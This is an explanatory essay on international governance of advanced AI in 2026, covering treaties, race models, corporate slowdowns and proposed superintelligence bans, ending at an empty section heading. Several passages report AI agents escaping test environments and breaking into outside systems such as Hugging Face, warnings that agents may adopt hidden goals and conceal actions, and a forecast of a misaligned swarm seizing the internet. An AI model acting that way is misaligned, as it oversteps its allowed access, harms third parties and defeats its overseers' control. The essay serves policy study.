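# International Treaties and Alliances for Governing Advanced AI, and the Place of Critics in Development Decisions

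## Who decides about advanced AI today

International AI governance consists of the agreements, institutions and informal arrangements through which states try to manage, across borders, how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the recent debate has been about advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their expected successors. A general-purpose system can write software, discuss a diagnosis and plan an experiment, while a narrow one does a single job, such as screening eye scans for disease. As of December 2026, no treaty in force limits how powerful a system anyone may train. Some governments, scientists and campaigners want such a treaty. Others think states would not keep to it, or that it would slow progress too much. People also disagree about how much say critics of these systems should have before a developer (a company or state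 body that trains advanced AI) goes ahead.

### Superintelligence and training compute

Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, and researchers disagree about how soon it could, or whether it ever will. The word also has a looser official use. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence", or "SI", President Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). An "SI dialogue" between the two governments may therefore cover only systems already on sale.

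Developers train these systems using software that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well on huge quantities of text, code and other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training a model with more than 10²³ FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026). A tenth of that, 10²² FLOP, would take 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a week. That estimate comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), an example treaty text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants superintelligence development halted.

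Training leading models takes far more computation than this. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It puts Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶, though it labels that estimate speculative. At the speed in the treaty example, 16 chips would take about 40 years to train GPT-4 and more than 900 to train Grok 4. Training Grok 4 in three months would take about 60,000 chips. Real training runs vary in efficiency, so these figures show only the rough scale.

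Sixty thousand specialised chips are hard to hide because they need a large building and a large power supply, and very few firms can sell them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025, found several steps in the supply chain where one company holds at least 80% of the world market. Nvidia in the United States designs the leading chips, TSMC in East Asia manufactures them, and ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Outsiders can also estimate a model's training compute when the developer does not disclose it. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* notes that these estimates continue even though leading developers have stopped reporting their models' parameter counts.

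This visibility has limits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so the 60,000 chips in the example are about a third of one percent of the total. The 16 chips in the smaller example fit in a couple of servers, which satellites can't detect. Compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. The same index describes a small open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that comes close to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly because its developers chose and cleaned the training data better. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting model, but compute is what inspectors can count.

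### The companies and the governments above them

According to figures cited by the UN panel, 59 of the notable AI models of 2025 came from American institutions, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. Private companies produced 91% of all these models. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China held 15%. The model counts understate the concentration, because many notable models are well behind the leaders. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

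Most of the people who decide about advanced AI are executives at a few American firms (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. They choose how large a training run to pay for, what data to use, which dangers to test for, what result counts as too dangerous, and whether to release the model anyway. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed their risk thresholds, but they wrote those thresholds themselves, and the UN panel found no standard evaluation or outside verification to support them. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went further and announced slowdowns, as ABC News reported in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

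How a developer releases a model matters as much as whether it does. A developer that runs a model on its own computers and sells access can later restrict or withdraw it. A developer that publishes the weights lets anyone download, run and alter the model, and can do almost nothing to prevent misuse. There are good reasons to publish weights, since a hospital or a government can then keep its data on its own computers, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. But nobody can reverse the decision, including the developer's own government. Even the treaty text by Scher and colleagues, which is among the strictest such proposals, treats the use of already published models as impossible to prevent and aims to stop only large modifications to them.

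Cloud providers also have influence over AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they train on and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. These providers could refuse to rent to AI developers, but they seem unlikely to turn away their largest customers over a safety concern unless a law required it.

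Governments can overrule any company on their own territory, but how far they have tried varies widely. The European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The UN panel describes national laws that contradict one another, with no shared method of managing risk and no comparable standards for evaluating models.

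A government also needs to know what it is regulating. Some laws mandate disclosures, but government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share, and the panel judges that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up. The panel also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, addressed that gap in November 2026, arguing that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

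Two governments could stop or redirect most frontier AI development through domestic law alone, while the other 190 or so would have to persuade them to do it. This is the basic reason people seek international agreements.

### Treaties, declarations and alliances

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. It takes effect in steps, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most of the world's states renounced nuclear weapons, illustrates. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. A government that signs a treaty declares that it means to join and must not undermine the treaty's purpose, but it is not yet bound by the terms. Each state then ratifies the treaty, giving its final consent under its own constitution. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve before the president can ratify. Finally, the treaty enters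 into force when enough states have met a condition set in its text. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970. From then on it bound only the states that had ratified it. China and France, which both had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992, and India has never joined.

Those 20 months were quick for a treaty of that weight, but they are a long time in AI development. The UN panel cites research finding that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow to between seven and 32 times its starting value over 20 months, so the leading systems could easily be very different by the time negotiators finished a text.

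A declaration is a public statement of intent by states or companies that does not bind them in law. It needs no ratification, so it can appear within days, and companies can sign it alongside governments. The Paris Call of November 2026 is one example, and a signer that ignores it risks embarrassment at most. France published it as a press release (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026), and the Dutch government files the same text under "diplomatic statement" (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

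Governments can also reach an understanding without a common text, but this is weaker still, because much of a treaty's value comes from making the parties agree on one wording. After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May 2026, each side published its own account. *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, describes how the two accounts differed on several subjects. On AI, the US treasury secretary spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", while China's foreign ministry confirmed only an "intergovernmental dialogue". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes both.

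In the context of AI, an alliance is a group of some but not all states that act together, with or without a treaty. NATO is based on a treaty, but the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, is not.

### Critics: voice, access and veto

A critic is anyone, inside or outside a developer, who disputes whether or how it should build a system. Critics agree on very little. Some are safety researchers employed by developers. In September 2026, according to ABC News, one Anthropic researcher resigned over what he considered reckless risks, and another, a senior safety researcher who did not resign, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%. Scher and colleagues want a treaty to stop the race to superintelligence. Other scientists, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, think such fears are badly overstated.

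Labour and rights groups often care more about harm that is already happening. Rights groups can point to deepfake sexual abuse, whose victims are overwhelmingly women. The evidence on jobs is more mixed. The UN panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, but also Danish data showing almost no effect.

These differences matter for any plan to include critics. Someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction and someone who thinks that fear is a distraction may both ask for independent testing of a new model but want different tests.

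Critics can be included in a decision through voice, access or veto. Voice means that the people deciding hear the critic, or are required to. Access means that the critic can see the model, the test results and the record of incidents. Veto means that the critic can block the decision. Public discussion tends to treat the three as the same, but a company or government can give critics a great deal of voice without giving them access or a veto.

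In September 2026, the UN panel examined an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. But the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and it cannot order OpenAI to train its models differently.

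A critic might get a published summary, permission to question a model before its release, or a view of its inner workings. Seeing the inner workings can matter a lot. For example, researchers can train a detector on a model's internal activity to judge whether the model is being honest, but outsiders can check such a detector on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to that activity. Critics without access have to rely on guesswork, and the developer can always reply that they haven't seen the data. Employees may know more than any regulator but still be unable to stop a launch. Those who resign in protest usually get more public attention, but they lose their access immediately.

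Critics outside an AI developer and its home government cannot veto the training of advanced AI the way a regulator can block the sale of a new drug by withholding approval. Another government can keep a finished model off its own market, but that does not affect the training. Even a prime minister may only be able to make requests. In late November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of their research, asked AI companies to be transparent, and offered them the help of the government's AI Security Institute in evaluating their models, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

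Supporters of giving critics a veto argue that developers under commercial pressure can hear every warning and still proceed. Opponents argue that each additional veto holder makes it easier to block useful systems as well as dangerous ones, and that some holders would use the veto for reasons unrelated to safety. Both concerns seem right. How much each matters depends on who holds the veto, which decisions it covers, and what evidence they need to use it. A proposal that promises critics "a seat at the table" leaves out most of the information needed to judge it.

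### International steps in 2026

None of these produced a treaty.

- **14–15 May:** At a summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agree that their governments will hold talks on AI, which China confirms on 19 May, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- **1 July:** The UN panel publishes its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, days before a global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva.
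- **24–25 September:** At a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agree on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for serious incidents.
- **9 November:** France publishes the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security signed by states and companies.
- **23 November:** At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asks states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year.
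- **30 November:** Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, for agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

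## Why companies and single governments may not be enough

None of the international steps taken in 2026 requires anyone to slow down, so for now restraint is up to individual companies and governments. People who think this is not enough argue that AI can harm people who live far from its developer, that competition pushes developers to cut back on safety, and that very capable AI could leave a few people with too much power. Many also believe that anyone who bears a risk should have a say in it.

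### Harm to people elsewhere

A model with an internet connection can reach computers in any country. In the incident the UN panel examined, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident of its own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

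The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about a repeat with stronger models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's forecast, but the problem of borders would remain even if the damage were much smaller. If a hospital in Nairobi lost its records this way, it would have no regulator with power over the developer and could at best sue in a foreign court.

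The moral claim is that a country can use its own laws to accept a risk for its citizens, but it can't consent for the citizens of other countries. Amodei accepts a version of this. He wrote that "society must have a say" in how people use AI, and he counted time for public deliberation among the benefits of going slower.

The principle is harder to apply than it sounds. Coal plants and airlines also impose risks on foreigners, but each affected person doesn't get a veto. People who would benefit from AI have a stake too, and some of them want it sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The principle supports giving outsiders some say, but it doesn't establish whether they would favour slowing down.

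### How a race erodes safety

Developers might cut corners even if they would all prefer to be careful, because a careful developer that finishes second may gain very little. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem, which newer work such as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) still cites.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 point for its own success and 0 for a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds,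 the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams then settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose a team trims its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen one time in n, so it loses about ε/n. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and falls as μ grows and skill counts for more than corner-cutting.

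Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the cases where each team knows its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
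| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, giving rivals more information can make a disaster more likely. Two bitter rivals who know nothing take every precaution, but they cause a disaster 42% of the time once they can see each other's capability. A leader who sees a close competitor has a reason to cut safety. When everything is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, so at full enmity a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of only 0.3.

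However, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and they are less likely to win against more competitors. With μ = 5 and enmity (e) = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Full openness can also be safer than private knowledge when both μ and enmity are low.

Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI companies, so the percentages mean little outside the model. The directions of the effects are more useful, but they also depend on the assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the 2013 model hits all the teams equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which the risk falls only on the careless developer, which gives that developer its own reason to take care. A botched product launch looks more like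 the 2019 model, while a loss of control over a very capable system looks more like the 2013 one. The 2013 model also leaves out harm to anyone who isn't on a team.

The result about information concerns knowledge of how close rivals are to finishing, so it doesn't show that openness is bad in general. Knowing that a rival is taking precautions is different, and the teams in the model have no way to exchange promises about that. Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy about capability can make it harder to build trust. They suggested reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects and agreements that move the teams away from the equilibrium.

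### Two states deciding whether to race

A simpler example shows what such an agreement would have to do. Suppose two states each choose to hold back or race, and we score the results with invented numbers. If both hold back, each gets 70 points. If one races alone, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both race, each gets 60, because they spend heavily and neither gains a lead. If there is a catastrophe, both get 0. The table shows average scores at two levels of risk.

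| Choices | No catastrophe | Risk of 10% with one racer, 20% with two | Risk of 40% with one racer, 50% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 70 each | 70 each | 70 each |
| One races | 100 for the racer, 20 for the other | 90 and 18 | 60 and 12 |
| Both race | 60 each | 48 each | 30 each |

At the lower risks, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 90 points instead of 70 if the other holds back, and 48 instead of 18 if the other races. So both race and get 48 each, when they could have had 70 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Goodwill doesn't solve it, because even a state that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing. The states need a penalty for racing. If the penalty is worth more than 20 points, a state does better by holding back when its rival does too. If it is worth more than 30, a state does better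 by holding back even when its rival races.

At the higher risks, a state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because its payoff is 70 rather than the 60 it would get by racing. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too, for a payoff of 30 rather than 12. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. The states mainly need assurance about each other's restraint. On these numbers, a state should hold back once it is about 64% confident that the other will.

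A treaty without penalties would probably fail if the lone-racer risk is below 30%, the point at which racing alone is worth exactly 70. Above 30%, good inspections might be enough. But the two states may disagree about the risk. If one believes it is below 30%, that state will race, and the other, expecting this, will race too, even if it believes the risk is higher. Shared evidence about the danger may therefore matter as much as inspections.

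The example also treats a catastrophe as only 20 points worse than losing the race, and many people would rate extinction as far worse than that. If catastrophe counts as −200, holding becomes the better reply to a racer even at the higher risks, scoring −68 against −70 for racing. This is only because the second racer adds to the danger. If the risk were the same with one racer as with two, the catastrophe would reduce the value of both options equally, and racing would remain the best reply to racing however terrible the catastrophe was. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that when everyone shares the catastrophe and the winner gains a sizeable advantage, the players race no matter how large the catastrophe is.

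Other researchers doubt that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize and underestimate the risks, and that a state which races makes its opponents more likely to race too. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match humans across most intellectual work.) Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If these researchers are right, reaching an agreement depends largely on persuading governments that the danger is high, and the penalties for breaking it can be lighter. With many states instead of two, some may also free-ride, benefiting from others' restraint without restraining themselves.

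### Power in a few hands

Another concern, besides racing itself, is what the winner would do. Amodei often describes very capable AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quartz explains the phrase as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, coordinating flawlessly at machine speed, and raises the worry that power grows faster than the institutions meant to check it. Even a dictator needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom can refuse an order, but a ruler or company with enough obedient AI workers might not need them.

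Amodei has applied this worry mainly to authoritarian states. He also sees potential for abuse within democracies and supports legislation to protect civil liberties, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January. He wanted "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone", even while "good" actors gain the power to keep "bad" ones in check. This leaves open who decides which actors are good. Amodei runs one of the companies the worry applies to, and the US government also has an obvious interest in the answer.

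One remedy is to spread control more widely. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and partly by spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This conflicts with the race model, in which extra teams usually make disaster more likely and the best advice is to merge them. The conflict may be only partial, however. A single project that answered to many governments would reduce the number of competitors without putting any one company or government in control, and countries that had already agreed to go slowly could share the technology with less fear of a race.

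Opponents of global governance argue that an authority able to find every large computing cluster and stop any training run would itself hold enormous power. If a faction captured it, there would be no country outside its reach to resist or offer refuge. Supporters of a strict treaty concede that it would open some routes to authoritarian abuse, but judge the present course riskier. They can also limit the authority's power, for example by letting it inspect chips but not read private data, and by letting states withdraw. Each limit has a drawback. The right to withdraw, for instance, protects states from an oppressive authority but also lets them leave to join a race for advanced AI.

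### What companies did on their own in 2026

A company that slows down voluntarily is a useful test of whether rivalry is the problem. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident and because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He attributed the faster progress mainly to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two of work could now greatly reduce the risk.

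Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but the other two proposals depend on other companies and governments. Competitors that agree to hold back a product can violate competition law, so Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver from the US government, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

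The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told staff that the company was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other labs. On 12 September he said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. He said that shifting the focus to safety would have drawbacks but would be worthwhile to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)).

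This looks a little like the assurance version of the two-state example, in which each side will hold if it expects the other to. It also fits what Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, safety can help a team win staff and customers, whereas the race model assumes it only lowers the team's score. Amodei admits that a company sets an example most effectively when it is ahead, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

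On 29 September the White House obtained a broader promise. President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to:

- monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from entering other systems in unintended ways;
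- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- give an independent committee of the board oversight of all this.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, and none of its four layers gives a government any part in the checking. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The internal controls the accord asks for may produce such warnings, but executives and the board would still decide whether to act on them.

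In November Amodei went further in a second essay, proposing legislation and announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

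Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains their estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic postponed a training run but didn't stop its research, so much of the work towards better models continues. The two assessments are compatible because Amodei was measuring the sacrifice to Anthropic, while the forecasters were measuring the benefit to the world. The forecasters favour a pause, and they think their model slightly underestimates the delay. Even if the true delay is five times their estimate, six weeks of restraint by one company postponed dangerous capabilities by about two weeks.

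Anthropic's other experiment looks more promising. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland projects that if this practice continued throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay those milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. That projection is highly uncertain, and it generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

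### The case for leaving it to companies and nations

Some people think existing law already does most of what is necessary, and for hospitals they have a strong case. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes a passage arguing that regulation already imposes "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" on AI in highly consequential tasks. The passage cites US supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act. The paper replies that developers can skip such care outside fields like medicine, and gives the example of a hugely influential website that had just pushed out an untested update. Rules about use also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any doctor or bank had used them.

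Liability could help, since a developer that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it. But courts would first have to decide who is responsible. One reader of the AI Futures Project blog asked whether it should be the person who created the model or the one who wrote the prompts and surrounding software. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay, so a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the developer would leave most victims with nothing.

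The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with little setup time. Whether that would be enough depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and he hopes for an extra year or two. The United States probably couldn't get all of that time alone without losing its lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, and so would probably require international coordination. People who think six months would be enough have much less reason to want a treaty.

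A treaty would also be slow to negotiate. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If national legislatures are too slow for AI, negotiations among many countries are unlikely to be faster. This is a good reason to start with domestic rules and design them so that other countries can adopt them later.

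Others, such as LeCun, think advocates overstate the catastrophic risk. Some add that if nobody knows what goals future systems will have, that ignorance is no more a reason to slow down than to speed up. Someone can also accept that the risk is substantial and still prefer to race. If competition brings cures and growth sooner, the payoff when both states race in the two-state example might be 90 instead of 60. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, each state would then get 72 on average, slightly more than the 70 from holding back, so a treaty that stopped the race would leave both worse off. The strongest reply is that a mistake about delay is usually easier to correct than a catastrophe. But correcting it later doesn't help the people who die waiting for a cure, and the argument supports a short delay better than an indefinite one. The argument also gives both sides a reason to want outside evaluators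 and incident reports, which are far less burdensome than a halt and would show whether the danger is growing.

Governments give most weight to the objection that restraint hands the lead to rivals, and Amodei shares it. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep the export controls that limit China's access to chips. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate hard. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing the race. Lifland would give up some of the US lead to find out whether China would also hold back, whereas Amodei would keep more of it in case China would not.

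## What an AI treaty would forbid

Before two governments can jointly restrict AI development, they have to agree on what to restrict. They could ban systems with certain capabilities or uses, cap the computation used in training, ban some kinds of research, or pause development when a test reveals a danger. Many campaigners begin with a simpler demand, a ban on superintelligence.

### Public calls for a ban

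The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports it. The signers include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's website now lists 134,015 signatures.

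The one-sentence statement doesn't specify how to recognise superintelligence, who would judge that scientists had reached a consensus, or how to measure public support. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it first, the Marketing AI Institute reports. Ball expects a ban would lead governments, which already have armies and police, to set up one approved institution to build it. He is partly right, since Scher and colleagues' example treaty lists a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending its halt. But researchers could learn a lot from weaker systems before anyone started such a project. They couldn't reach certainty that way, so any "consensus" would be a judgement about how much risk to accept.

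In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, starts from the fact that engineers grow AI systems from data and do not know how they work inside. Amodei has put the share they understand at perhaps 3%. Miotti argues that even if one company learned to control superintelligence, nothing would stop another from building it without that knowledge. A treaty can be enforced for now because so few firms can make the chips, but better algorithms and smaller hardware could make a ban unenforceable within a few years.

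The weakest part of the case is the comparison with nuclear weapons. Miotti notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built them despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Miotti and Scher's group both think a single superintelligence could be enough to end humanity, so a ban on superintelligence with the same record would have failed four times. Miotti also argues that no country has an interest in building something that could overpower its own security forces. This will persuade only governments that already believe superintelligence would escape their control.

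Few governments have shown that they support a ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked Burnham to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that the ban was not the right approach.

### Red lines on capabilities and uses

A red line forbids a particular capability or use, whatever its benefits. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter from September 2025, asked governments to agree on a set of them by the end of 2026. Governments have not yet done so, and the deadline is less than a month away.

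A limit on use is easier to negotiate, since states can accept it without giving up any technology. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that they next promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. The victim of such an attack would probably notice it, but might not be able to prove who was responsible. A rule about use also assumes that somebody decides how a system is used, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company telling them to.

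A limit on capability would apply earlier, when a developer builds the system. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would set such a limit nationally. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

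The first definition is much looser than "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI. If Brockman is right, a court could find that a product already on sale is an illegal superintelligence.

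The bill also bans any system with one or more of six "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the first trait as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can already automate such research and hack into computers, which is another listed trait. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw today's leading models, and objects that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The sponsors might welcome a ban on current models, since they want a pause. But a government that wanted to ban only future systems would need a narrower text, probably with specific tests and score thresholds.

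Nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a developer relying on tests learns that a model is forbidden only after building it. Other governments find out later still, if at all. Some capabilities are also too dangerous to test for. Scher's group defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector can check by experiment. They therefore add a presumption that anyone who trains AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Those limits are mostly on the amount of computation used.

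### Caps on training compute

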